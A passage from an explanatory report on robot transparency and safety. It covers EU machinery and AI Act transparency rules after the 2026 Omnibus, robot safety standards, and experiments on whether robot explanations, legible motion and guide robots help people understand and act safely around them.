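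Other parts of Annex III do protect exposed persons. If an operator cannot see whether anyone is in the danger zone, and the control system does not block starting while someone is there, the machine must give a sound or light signal early enough for people to get away or stop it from starting. For a resident standing beside a parked robot, this signal is more useful than an explanation, and it avoids the problem of a message that comes too late to act on. Unsupervised machinery must also give a signal if a fault could endanger people.

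European Union law also requires that the information needed to control a machine be unambiguous and not overload the operator. Manufacturers must first reduce risks through safe design, then add protective devices, and then warn users about the risks that remain, the same order as in ISO 12100. Manuals for non-professional operators must suit the level of general education those operators can reasonably be expected to have, and must cover foreseeable misuse.

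Self-evolving machinery must also be able to record data on safety-related decisions made by its safety software, and keep the data for a year. The data is kept only to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies, so this provision gives an injured resident no right to see it.

The European Union gives some of its reasons in the Regulation's recitals. Consumers lack the knowledge and experience of professional users, and manufacturers should allow for this even when a machine only provides consumers with a service. Newer machines also depend less on human operators and can learn new actions. These are sensible reasons for caution, but they are not evidence that a robot's explanations prevent injuries.

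### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The EU's 2024 AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Others serve purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or school admissions. Machinery was originally in the part of Annex I to which the duties applied directly, so a manufacturer whose robot used AI to detect people in its path could have had to comply with both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation.

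The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, ended this overlap. It came into force on 27 July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that AI in machinery is now outside the direct scope of the high-risk rules. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028.

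The Commission must ensure that the new requirements reflect the AI Act's Articles 13 and 14, on information and human oversight. It does not have to reflect Article 26, which sets duties for organisations that use AI. A care home might therefore buy a robot designed for human oversight without a duty under the AI Act to train anyone to oversee it.

Until the Commission's additions apply, section 1.1.6(g) will be the main EU rule on what information a self-evolving robot gives the people working with it. The additions could apply about eighteen months after the Machinery Regulation does.

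The Omnibus also narrows the meaning of "safety component". AI that serves only non-safety aspects of user assistance or convenience no longer qualifies, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still does. The software behind the laundry robot's screen is hard to classify under this definition. If residents rely on "No one detected ahead" when they decide whether to step out, a false message could lead to an injury, even if the manufacturer calls the messages a convenience. Anyone who argues that explanations keep people safe should probably accept that the software producing them is a safety component.

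### The AI Act's articles on information

Five articles of the AI Act bear on what people learn about a system. They are binding, but they protect different people.

| Article | Who has the duty | Who benefits | What they get | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | Instructions on capabilities, limits and foreseeable risks | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
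| 14 | Provider | People who oversee the system | A design that lets them understand, override and stop it | Same dates |
| 26 | Deployer | Overseers, workers and people subject to certain decisions | Training and authority for overseers; notice of use for the others | Same dates |
| 50 | Provider or deployer | People who interact with AI or are exposed to some of its uses | Mainly notice that AI is involved | 2 August 2026 |
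| 86 | Deployer | People affected by certain decisions | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, but see below |

The provider is whoever develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, defines a deployer as a person or body using an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional use. A hospital that uses diagnostic software is a deployer. It receives the instructions that Article 13 requires, and its doctors may or may not see them. Its patients are not deployers and have no right to the instructions under that article. Someone who uses an AI system privately at home is not a deployer either.

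Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must describe features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable". A system that gives no reasons for individual results could therefore comply, as long as deployers can still interpret those results and use them appropriately.

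Article 14 comes closest to the argument for transparency as a safety measure. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard that output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The lawmakers recognised this danger, but their remedy assumes that people who know about the bias will resist it, which randomised trials with clinicians can test.

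The European Union weakened the duty to train people when it amended the AI Act in 2026. The Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy". Providers and deployers now need only take measures to help staff develop it, and do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act mostly concerns disclosure. A chatbot's provider must make sure that people know they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious. The article does not require a robot to signal to a resident that it is about to move. According to the timeline in FEDIL's *AI Act update*, Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but providers of generative systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as artificial.

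Only Article 86 gives the person affected a right to an explanation, which EdLaw's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* summarises as covering individual decisions based on Annex III systems. A pupil who loses a college place because of an AI system's assessment could use it, but a patient whose doctor followed diagnostic software usually could not, because most such software is classed as high-risk under Annex I, as a medical device. The explanation comes after the decision, so it may help with an appeal but will rarely prevent an injury. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86 by name, but the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so the right seems to have little practical effect before then.

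A provider that lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, provided the design does not change significantly. The Commission may also limit how Articles 13 and 14 apply to products, such as medical devices, where other EU law gives equal protection.

The EU delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not claim that the duties were unnecessary for safety. The recitals to the Omnibus still list a lack of transparency among the specific risks of AI, alongside bias and unpredictable behaviour.

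### Medical software in the United States

In June 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator published joint, non-binding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. Unlike Article 13, they list patients and caregivers, as well as clinicians, among the people who may need information. Under the principles, manufacturers should communicate a device's intended use, performance, risks and known limitations, and should consider providing information when clinicians need it in their work.

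The principles cover a device's logic only "when available", so a manufacturer can follow them even if nobody can explain the device's reasoning. The regulators argue that good information helps users notice errors and falling performance. They built on earlier guidance and a public workshop that the FDA held in 2021, and did not report trials in which transparency made patients safer.

In 2016 the US Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must, among other conditions, let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software. This gives developers a commercial motive to explain the recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so it does not help a radiologist who wants to know why a program flagged a scan.

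### Robot safety standards

Robot safety standards are voluntary, but they can have legal effect in the EU. If the EU has formally recognised a standard under the Machinery Regulation, authorities presume that a manufacturer who follows it has met the legal requirements the standard covers.

ISO 10218:2025 is the main standard for industrial robots, including cobots, with one part covering the robot and the other the whole installation around it. The standard relies mostly on engineering measures, such as stopping the robot when a worker comes too close or limiting how hard it can press against her. Manufacturers and installers must also supply markings, warnings and instructions. The previous edition, from 2011, required robots designed for collaborative operation to show visibly when they were in that mode. Workers could tell from this that a robot was in a mode meant for sharing their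 space, but not where its arm would go next.

ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers personal care robots such as mobile servants and machines that carry people. It treats people's lack of awareness of a robot as a hazard, since a quiet robot can come up behind someone. It treats a robot's wrong autonomous decisions as a separate hazard. The laundry robot could address the first hazard by beeping as it moves. The resident would then know it was coming, but not whether it had detected her.

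ISO is still preparing ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that have to balance actively, which would cover many humanoids in industrial settings. Cutting the power, the usual emergency measure, can make such a robot fall over. A worker who sees it stop may think the danger has passed just as it begins to topple. It would make sense for the standard to require a signal warning people to keep clear as well as one showing that the robot has stopped.

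Neither ISO 10218 nor ISO 13482 requires a robot to explain its actions. Level 3 of IEEE 7001 does, but that standard is voluntary. The EU Machinery Regulation will require some robots to explain their actions to their operators, and Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation. None of these binding rules entitles a resident to know why a laundry robot has stopped in front of her, or the owner of a robot vacuum to know why it has gone under the stairs.

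The rules on physical contact are based on much stronger evidence than the rules on communication. ISO drew on a German study to set limits for cobots. The study measured when 100 volunteers first felt pain as a device pressed on 29 points of the body. An engineer can check a robot's force against those limits, but ISO has no similar figure for how much a worker must understand, or how early, to get out of the way in time.

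## Experiments on whether people understand a robot better when it shows its reasoning

Two experiments from the University of Bath tested whether people understand a robot better when they can see how it chooses its actions. *Improving Robot Transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) used R5, a small tracked robot that searches a space for people.

R5's software has six goals, called drives. Each drive has a priority and a condition that triggers it. The robot acts on the triggered drive with the highest priority, and drops it partway through if a higher-priority drive is triggered.

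| Drive, highest priority first | What triggers it | What R5 does |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Time since the last sleep, but only near an obstacle | Shuts down for a fixed period to save its battery |
| Protect Motors | The motors draw too much current, for example because R5 is jammed | Stops, signals for help and waits |
| Moving So Look | R5 is moving but its head is not scanning | Scans ahead for obstacles |
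| Detect Human | R5 has moved on from the last person it found, and senses heat near an obstacle | Moves about and flashes coloured lights, so that the person moves and sets off the heat sensor again |
| Emergency Avoid | Sensors at its corners detect something close | Reverses a little and turns towards the clearer side |
| Roam | R5 is not asleep | Drives around, slowing down and turning for obstacles |

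Sleep starts with a very low priority, which rises until the robot has slept. The robot sleeps only near an obstacle because people might trip over it in the middle of the floor. R5 also stops when it needs to scan or when its motors are under strain, so someone watching it has much the same trouble telling why it stopped as the resident in front of the stopped laundry robot.

The researchers built a live display that shows the robot's drives as a labelled diagram and highlights each one as the robot acts on it. They hid most of the finer detail and did not explain the diagram to anyone.

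In the first study, 45 people watched a five-minute video of R5 online. The researchers split them into two groups with similar numbers of men, women and programmers, and only one group's video included the display. Participants then described the robot's task, why its lights flashed and what the person in the video was doing. A researcher scored each answer out of 2 without knowing which group the person was in. The average total score was 1.86 out of 6 without the display and 3.39 with it. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference (p = 0.0065).

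In the second study, 55 adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the robot in a pen for at least three minutes. Average scores were 1.89 without the display and 3.52 with it (p = 0.0013). The gain was large in both studies, at about 0.9 standard deviations.

### How far to trust the Bath results

In Bristol, the researchers switched the display on for some periods and off for others instead of randomising visitors. The visitors who saw it were on average eight years younger and included more science graduates. These differences probably do not explain the result, since the video study found almost the same effect with matched groups.

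A more important limitation is that viewers could answer some questions by copying labels from the screen, without being able to say what R5 would do next. The label "Detect Human", for example, gives much of the answer to a question about the robot's task, and visitors in Bristol could keep watching while they filled in the questionnaire. The labels are still useful information, so showing them has a real benefit. Only one researcher marked the answers, so there is no check on how consistent the marking was.

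The display helped some people far more than others, and many who saw it still had a poor idea of what R5 was doing. One participant with a science or technology degree thought it was mapping the area and might throw something into a bucket. Others thought it was looking for certain colours or trying to work out an abstract picture in its pen. Wortham and colleagues suggest that people who lack an accurate model of the robot make up a plausible story from whatever is around it.

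People did worst on the question closest to the resident's. The researchers asked viewers of the video why the robot stopped every so often. Only one gave the intended answer, that it was sleeping, even though the display highlighted Sleep each time. The researchers dropped the question as ambiguous because R5 also stops briefly to scan. In Bristol they reworded it to mention the lights going out, and six of 55 visitors got it right. They counted this fourth question in the Bristol scores, which should have raised the maximum to 8, but they still report the maximum as 6. The scores may therefore make visitors' understanding look better than it was.

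Participants also said whether they understood what the robot was trying to do. In the video study, 68% of those without the display said they did, although their average score was below 2 out of 6. In Bristol, the display raised the share who said they understood from 50% to 89%. A researcher who asked only this question would have concluded that nearly everyone with the display understood R5.

Among viewers of the video, 65% of those who saw the display said that R5 was "thinking", against 36% of those who did not, a difference that was only just significant. The researchers had expected the display to make the robot seem more like a machine. They suggest that people assume moving around a room is easy, and are surprised by how many steps it takes. In Bristol the difference was smaller and not significant. In both studies, the display made no difference to how intelligent people thought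 the robot was.

### Voice and appearance

People can't read a screen while looking elsewhere. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers (2017) had the robot announce its choice of behaviour aloud instead. They report that this significantly improved understanding, by an amount comparable to the display, and had no significant effect on people's emotional response.

Speech may have a drawback. In his 2018 doctoral thesis, *Using Other Minds*, Wortham found that people who watched a video of a robot said they were much more confident that they understood it when it talked. He suggests that talking robots might deceive us more easily than silent ones. The thesis also includes online experiments with larger, international samples, so the evidence that transparency helps does not come only from the hundred people in the first two studies. But people's mental models of the robot did not score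 above 59% for accuracy in any of his experiments.

Wortham also tested the effect of appearance by fitting the robot with a simple bee-like cover. People understood the robot somewhat better with the cover on, perhaps because they watched it more closely. But the cover drew their attention away from the transparency measures, which then helped less. A care home that wants a friendly-looking robot might therefore need to make the robot's signals more noticeable.

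Appearance also affects the explanations that people expect. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, showed 180 people in the UK a picture of a household robot. A third saw a Toyota robot that looks like a machine, a third saw the small humanoid Nao, and the rest saw Nadine, which closely resembles a woman. Each participant read descriptions of ten things the robot had done, mostly household chores, and for each one wrote the reason they would expect the robot to give.

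Most of the 1,800 explanations, for all three robots, implied that the robot could perceive, want or think. People gave more such explanations the more human the robot looked. The researchers counted even "The fridge was empty", reasoning that the robot must have perceived it. This broad criterion inflates the total but should not affect the comparison between robots.

Kopecka and Such did not test whether people understand a robot better when it gives the explanations they expect, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. A designer who followed these expectations might have the laundry robot say "I saw you coming". This would sound natural, but it would suggest that the robot sees as a person does, even though its sensors tend to miss walking frames.

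### How software writes an explanation

R5's designers wrote its drives by hand, so their display could show what had actually selected each action. Many newer robots choose actions with neural networks, whose internal numbers do not correspond to named goals. Researchers can still try to explain such a robot by studying its behaviour from outside. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Your Agent*, and Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, do this in five steps:

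1. They record many situations, or states, together with the action that the robot or software agent took in each.
2. They train a decision tree to imitate the agent. A decision tree is a branching series of simple questions, such as "Is there rubble in this room?", that ends in an action.
3. To explain one action, they follow the tree's questions and answers from the top down to that action. This gives them a short list of conditions, called a decision path.
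4. They turn the path into text with a template. They add a description of the agent's surroundings, a note on what the path means and some sample explanations.
5. They give all of this to a large language model, which writes the explanation.

The second step looks for the tree π̂ that disagrees with the agent least:

π̂ = arg min_{π ∈ Π} E[L(s, a, π)]

Π is the set of trees under consideration, *s* is a state and *a* is the action the agent took in it. *L* is a penalty for choosing a different action, and E averages the penalty over the states. A tree that makes one small mistake may reach a state the agent never encountered and then make worse mistakes. The training method therefore lets the tree choose the actions and adds the states it reaches to the data.

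Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a simulated search-and-rescue task in a grid of rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. For example, if the engineer walks past some rubble and the decision path contains only questions about unexplored rooms, the language model can infer that the engineer is exploring first and leaving the rubble for later.

A simpler method is to give the language model a log of the agent's past states and actions and let it find the pattern. This failed when the agents did something unexpected. Zhang and colleagues picked 20 moments when an agent that explored before clearing rubble happened to act just like one that cleared rubble straight away. With the decision path, the model identified the agent's strategy in 90% of these cases. It never did so with the log or with no information about past behaviour. It assumed that an agent on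 a rescue mission would deal with rubble and victims immediately, the same kind of mistake as the laundry robot's false "Waiting for the lift" message.

### Why a fluent explanation can be unfaithful

The decision path does not guarantee a faithful explanation either. The tree copies the agent's actions but may reach them for different reasons. Suppose the laundry robot slows down near doors because its neural network responds to a change in floor colour there. A tree built from data on the robot's position but not on floor colour could only link the slowing to the doors. Its explanation, "I slow down near doors", would stop being accurate if a new carpet removed the colour change.

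The language model can also add details that are not in the path. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that no explanation produced this way after the event is guaranteed to represent the agent's real decision process, but they argue that it only has to be faithful enough to be useful. This argument, like other defences of approximate models, is weaker when a robot malfunctions, because a tree trained on the robot's normal behaviour may describe its faulty behaviour poorly.

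In a 2023 study, Zhang and colleagues could check explanations for invented content because their simulated agents followed rules that the researchers had written. They counted the explanations by GPT-4, a language model released that year, that contained false information. Depending on the situation, the share was 0% to 15% when the explanations were based on a decision path and 12% to 60% when the model had no information about the agent's behaviour. Explanations based on the log sometimes contained false information more often than those based on no information, apparently because the model was more cautious when it had none.

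Newer language models may invent less, but they still cannot find the real reason for an action if neither the log nor the path contains it. The method also needs structured data, such as a list of rooms and their contents, so it could not work directly from a robot's camera images. With a real neural network, there are no written rules to check an explanation against, so it would be much harder to measure how often the language model invents something.

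### Whether people can predict what the agent will do

The 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues is the best test of whether explanations help people predict an agent's behaviour. They showed 29 university students what a simulated agent had done so far and asked them to predict its next move. The students then read an explanation, marked anything that seemed false or illogical, and predicted again.

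Explanations based on a decision path multiplied students' odds of a correct prediction by about 4, compared with no explanation. A student who would otherwise be right half the time would be right about 80% of the time. The students did about as well with these explanations as with ones written by a human expert. Some of the gain may have come from a second attempt at the same question, but the students had a second attempt with every kind of explanation, and their odds of a correct prediction were still 14 times higher with the decision path than with the log.

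Together, these two figures suggest that explanations based on the log were worse than none. A person who was correct 50% of the time without an explanation might have been correct only about 22% of the time with one. Zhang and colleagues did not set out to test this comparison, so it needs confirming, but it fits with their finding that the log often led the language model to the wrong strategy.

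The students could not reliably tell which explanations contained invented content. The study may have been too small to detect a weak ability to do so, though a weak ability would offer little protection. The students also did not significantly prefer the explanations based on the decision path to those based on the log. In interviews, some said they knew that an explanation did not match the agent's strategy but liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of a different agent.

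Asking people which explanation they find helpful is a poor way to learn which one helps them. Zhang and colleagues relied on this question in their 2023 study, collecting 1,106 judgements from 40 people, who preferred explanations based on the decision path. But people's judgements of the log-based explanations did not differ significantly between those that contained invented content and those that did not.

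Narayan's 2025 thesis, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, used a harder test, in which people had to predict a robot's route on maps they had not seen before. The 39 participants learned online how two simulated robots choose their routes. One was a taxi that delivered packages and went around mud unless the detour was too long. Coloured shapes represented the mud and other features, so participants could not rely on common sense.

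Participants watched correct routes and then practised with feedback. One group predicted routes, a second predicted routes and explained their reasoning, and a third saw a wrong route, explained the mistake and corrected it. Everyone took a test immediately afterwards, and 30 people returned for a second test 24 to 36 hours later.

How people practised made no significant difference to their scores on either test, and the results supported none of the thesis's six hypotheses. The abstract nevertheless claims that wrong examples and self-explanation improve retention, because those two groups got slightly more routes right in the second test while the control group got fewer. With 8 to 12 people returning in each group, chance could easily have produced this difference (p = 0.59). On the immediate test, people did much better with the taxi than with the other robot, whose trade-offs were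 harder to judge, so the difficulty of the robot's rules seems to have mattered more than how people practised. Everyone saw the correct routes, so the thesis cannot show how much those demonstrations helped.

### Explaining what the robot does not know

A robot can also report gaps in its own knowledge. This is perhaps the most useful kind of explanation for safety, because it shows people what to correct. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) tested it in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, using a robot arm that people guide by hand to teach it to carry a mug across a table.

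The software checks demonstrations for inconsistency. If a person keeps the mug upright every time but moves it past the laptop at widely varying distances, either the distance does not matter or the person was not thinking about it. The robot cannot tell which, so it asks for more demonstrations and states that it is uncertain about the distance.

In the experiment, 12 people each corrected the arm under three conditions. In one they got no guidance, in another they first watched the arm carry the mug as it had learned to, and in the third the arm told them in a short sentence what it was uncertain about. The researchers chose the gap in advance, so this explanation was always right. Nearly all participants reported concentrating on the relevant rule after the explanation, but they often picked the wrong one after watching the arm.

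It is less clear whether the robot learned more as a result. Merker and colleagues scored the robot's performance against the standards it was supposed to learn. The score rose by 0.021 after explanations, but fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after people had watched the arm. However, only the explanation condition used learning software that gave extra weight to the rule people had been asked to think about. The researchers argue that only this condition gave the robot information about what people were attending to. When they applied the same weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The explanations also did not reduce people's workload, and no more people preferred them than preferred watching the arm.

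The explanation also made people less consistent about the rules the robot had not mentioned. For example, someone thinking about the laptop might swing the mug closer to a person at the table. If a robot poses several hazards, naming one may make people less careful about the others.

### Trust and satisfaction

In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) measured how people felt about a robot's explanations but did not test what they understood. Their robot guide dog led 12 people along a hallway, two of them blind or visually impaired and ten sighted but wearing eye masks. Every few seconds, a language model described what was happening in eight words or fewer, such as "Chair on left, moving right".

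The researchers compared three versions. The first mentioned only obstacles, and the second also described the planned route. The third was similar to the second but spoke every two seconds instead of every three. People were most satisfied with the second version, which scored 3.74 out of 5, compared with 3.26 for the third. The second also had the highest average trust score, but its lead over the third was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

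Satisfaction and trust were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.949), and Young and colleagues conclude that better explanations are critical for increasing trust. But people answered both sets of questions right after each walk, so the answers may reflect a single overall impression of the robot. The study also had no condition in which the robot stayed silent, so it cannot show that explanations increased trust.

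In the second and third versions, the robot sometimes announced a turn that did not exist. The version that people found most satisfying therefore misinformed them occasionally. One sighted participant noticed a mismatch and became less satisfied, but a blind user may have no quick way to check. Both blind or visually impaired participants said that the robot's definite tone made them trust it more, and one said "it wasn't guessing". Wortham raised this risk about talking robots, and it is greater when the listener depends on the robot to get around.

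### Which studies tested prediction

| Study | Robot or agent | What participants did | Tested prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wortham and colleagues | Real robot, on video and live | Described what it was doing and why | No |
| Zhang and colleagues (2023) | Simulated | Judged which explanation was more helpful | No |
| Zhang and colleagues (2025) | Simulated | Predicted its next move and compared explanations | Yes |
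| Narayan | Simulated | Predicted its route on new maps | Yes |
| Merker and colleagues | Real robot arm | Corrected it by hand | No |
| Young and colleagues | Real robot guide dog | Rated their trust and satisfaction | No |
| Kopecka and Such | Pictures of robots | Wrote the explanations they expected | No |

Only two of these studies tested whether people could predict behaviour, and only the 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues compared explanations with no explanation. Both prediction studies used simulated agents on a grid, and participants had time to think. The guide dog study measured only satisfaction and stated trust, and the 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues measured only how helpful people found the explanations.

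The Bath experiments are good evidence that a display helps people describe what a real robot is doing. People who can describe a robot better can probably also predict it somewhat better, but a visitor who has learned that R5 looks for people may still not know which way it will turn. The agents in both prediction studies followed their rules throughout. Neither study asked anyone to predict a robot that had failed to detect a person, although this is when the resident would most need to know what the laundry robot was about to do.

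## Experiments on whether people act more safely around a transparent robot

A worker who can predict where a robot arm will go may still reach in front of it. Safety experiments therefore need to record what people do, such as how close they stand, when they start to move, and whether they follow a robot when it is wrong. Legible motion, in which a robot's movement shows its goal early, has the most precise theory of how it should affect people nearby.

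### Inferring the goal of a movement

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, use Bayes' rule to derive a formula for an observer's guess about a robot's goal. They assume that an observer finds a path exponentially less likely the higher its value under a cost function. The probability of seeing a partial path, given a goal, is the share of all routes to that goal that begin with that path, with lower-value routes weighted more heavily. Summing over every route would be impractical, so they use only the route with the lowest value, which is a good approximation when the cost function is quadratic.

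Suppose a cobot is reaching for one of two cups, which stand 40 cm ahead of its hand and 10 cm to either side. The worker beside it thinks both are equally likely. As in *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization* (2020), let the cost of a path be its length, and let every 3 cm count as one unit. The distance that the hand has already covered is the same whichever cup it is going to, so it cancels out. The cups are also equally far from the start, which leaves only the remaining distances, *d_L* to the left cup and *d_R* to the right one:

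P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d_L − d_R) / 3))

The table compares a straight path to the right cup with a legible path that swings out to the right first.

| Hand's position | Path | Distance to left cup | Distance to right cup | P(right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm forward, 2.5 cm right | Straight | 32.5 cm | 30.9 cm | 63% |
| 10 cm forward, 10 cm right | Legible | 36.1 cm | 30.0 cm | 88% |
| 20 cm forward, 5 cm right | Straight | 25.0 cm | 20.6 cm | 81% |
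| 20 cm forward, 13 cm right | Legible | 30.5 cm | 20.2 cm | 97% |

A worker who waits until she is 85% sure of the robot's goal could act when the hand on the legible path is 10 cm forward, but would still be waiting when the hand on the straight path is halfway to the goal. The legible path is less than 4 cm longer. Dragan and Srinivasa score a path by averaging the probability of the true goal over time, giving more weight to earlier moments. If the hand moves forward at a steady speed and each moment is weighted by the time remaining, scoring only these two positions gives 0.70 for the straight path and 0.92 for the legible one.

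A path that makes a robot's goal clearer can also be more dangerous. When Dragan and Srinivasa added an obstacle to a simulated scene, the legible path passed closer to it than people would expect, because the path curved towards the obstacle to avoid suggesting the wrong goal. If the obstacle were a worker's forearm, the planner would have to make the path somewhat less legible to keep its distance.

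Exaggeration also stops helping after a point. Dragan and Srinivasa's cost function rewards ever wider swings, but very wide ones confused people and made them less confident about what the robot was doing. The researchers therefore capped the path's cost.

The formula also assumes that designers know which path people expect. The researchers asked five people with no technical background how a two-armed robot called HERB would reach for an object, and got five different answers. One expected the robot to move one joint at a time.

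### Legible motion in a shared task

Dragan and colleagues tested legible motion with 18 people who prepared tea orders alongside a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the participant collected ingredients from bins of the matching colour. Participants therefore had to work out which cup the robot was reaching for before they could start. Everyone worked with legible motion, predictable motion and purely functional motion, which reaches the cup without hitting anything but need not be efficient. The researchers balanced the sequence of motion types across the group. The main results come from the third of the four tea orders, when the two remaining cups stood close together.

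Participants identified the cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = 0.01), and 17 of the 18 were faster. When the cups were far apart, the two kinds of motion worked equally well. Even with the cups close together, total task time did not differ significantly (p = 0.27). This was partly because some people who had guessed correctly looked back at the robot to check, which is probably worth the time for safety.

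Functional motion did much worse than the others, partly because the planner produces a different path each time and the researchers picked the least legible from a small set. One participant said the robot "tricked me".

Some participants leaned away from the arm during functional motion and took a curved route to the tray. Most were comfortable enough to keep working while it moved. They complained that it was hard to coordinate with, not that it was unsafe. Participants felt equally safe with predictable and legible motion. The researchers timed participants' actions but did not measure how far they stayed from the arm or whether they touched it.

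The study is good evidence that legible motion speeds up coordination, but it does not show whether legible motion prevents collisions. Legible motion might even bring people closer to a robot. If some workers keep back because they are unsure where the robot will go, they may move in sooner when its motion shows its goal early. Moving in sooner does no harm as long as the robot goes where it seems to be going.

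Newer work has made the tasks more realistic. *Through the Clutter* (2024) criticises earlier evaluations for using uncluttered scenes, simulated videos or a mathematical score in place of people. In its experiment, people watch a real robot arm in person as it moves in a cluttered workspace, but the experiment still tests whether they can tell which object the arm is reaching for.

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) is more directly relevant to safety because it concerns people who supervise and correct a robot. It cites earlier studies in which legible motion improved people's comfort, trust and sense of safety, and describes the effect of legibility on their corrections as largely unexplored. A supervisor who feels safer may be less inclined to step in, so ratings of comfort, trust and perceived safety can't replace a count of the errors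 she catches.

*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) applies the idea to robots that share control with a user, such as an arm that she steers with a joystick. The robot has no goal of its own, so it has to infer hers. Its movement shows which object it thinks she wants, and the amount of control it takes over shows how confident it is. This seems a promising way to expose errors, because the user knows which object she wants and can see at once if the robot has inferred the wrong one.

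### Signs, pointing arms and projected paths

*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes how Wagner's group designed a robot to guide people out of a building. They compared a plain mobile robot with versions that added fixed signs, a changing display or arms that could point. People watched each robot give four instructions, from nearby and from further away, and said what they thought each instruction meant. The clearest design combined a changing display with several arms. According to Wagner's slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, movement alone was not enough to convey the instructions, and the display worked very well only at close range. Results were similar whether people saw the robot in a simulation, on video or in person.

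Industrial vehicles, such as the forklift Hellström and Bensch describe, can project their route onto the floor, so workers can see whether they are standing in it without having to infer the route. Hellström and Bensch did not test the forklift with users. To find out whether projection makes people safer, researchers could count how often workers step into the vehicle's path with the projector on and off. They should include trials in which the vehicle leaves the projected route, since a worker who has learned to trust the light may stand just beside it.

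Augmented reality can show the same route through a headset or phone, but only to people using one. A visitor without either would get no warning, and workers who could see the route might forget that the visitor could not.

### The evacuation experiment

Wagner's group used its guide robot in the best-known experiment on whether people follow a faulty machine. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports that all 26 participants followed the robot in a staged fire, although it had just guided half of them badly.

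Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes an experiment in which a robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side led each of 26 participants to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. It led 13 participants there efficiently and the other 13 by a roundabout route, entering the wrong room and circling twice.

Participants then closed the door, filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. Nobody had told them to expect an emergency. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit in red. Its white arms pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the doorway participants had come in by, which had exit signs.

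The researchers then tried three variants with 16 more people, labelled "broken robot", "immobilized robot" (five people) and "incorrect guidance" (six people) in Wagner's slides. Several participants saw the robot stop on the way to the conference room and heard an experimenter say it had broken down. Some later saw it point to a dark room with furniture blocking the way.

Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 participants across the main experiment and its variants followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left through the marked exit. Since everyone in the main experiment followed it, 11 of the 16 people in the variants must have followed it too. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the only way the researchers found to stop people following the robot was to have it make errors during the emergency itself.

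The robot was transparent in one respect, because its arms showed clearly where it was directing people. Participants who had seen it circle also had direct evidence of its limits, which is more than most explanations provide. They followed it anyway, either because they did not conclude that it was unreliable or because that conclusion did not change what they did. The researchers did not compare a robot that explained itself with one that did not, so the experiment can't show whether a warning about its reliability would have helped.

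### Doubts and follow-up studies

Participants had some reason to follow the robot. The smoke was in the hallway they had come through, so it made sense to try another exit. According to Wagner's slides, few people noticed the exit sign, so most were probably not choosing the robot over the sign. Participants also gave the emergency low scores for realism. The researchers suggested that people may have known they were in no danger, followed out of politeness, or thought they had to follow to complete the study. Most participants were students, who may trust technology more than other people do.

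These explanations fit the dark room less well, where following the robot was plainly a bad idea. But only six people took part in that variant, so it is weak evidence of how common such behaviour is.

Simulations have produced different results. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes simulated evacuations in which people navigated a virtual maze and chose whether to use a robot guide. According to Georgia Tech, people in its simulation research did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Nayyar and Wagner also tested the effect of a crowd in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2019), and Wagner's 2021 article reports the share of people who followed the robot.

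| What people had seen | One robot led them all the way | Robots pointed them from one to the next |
|---|---|---|
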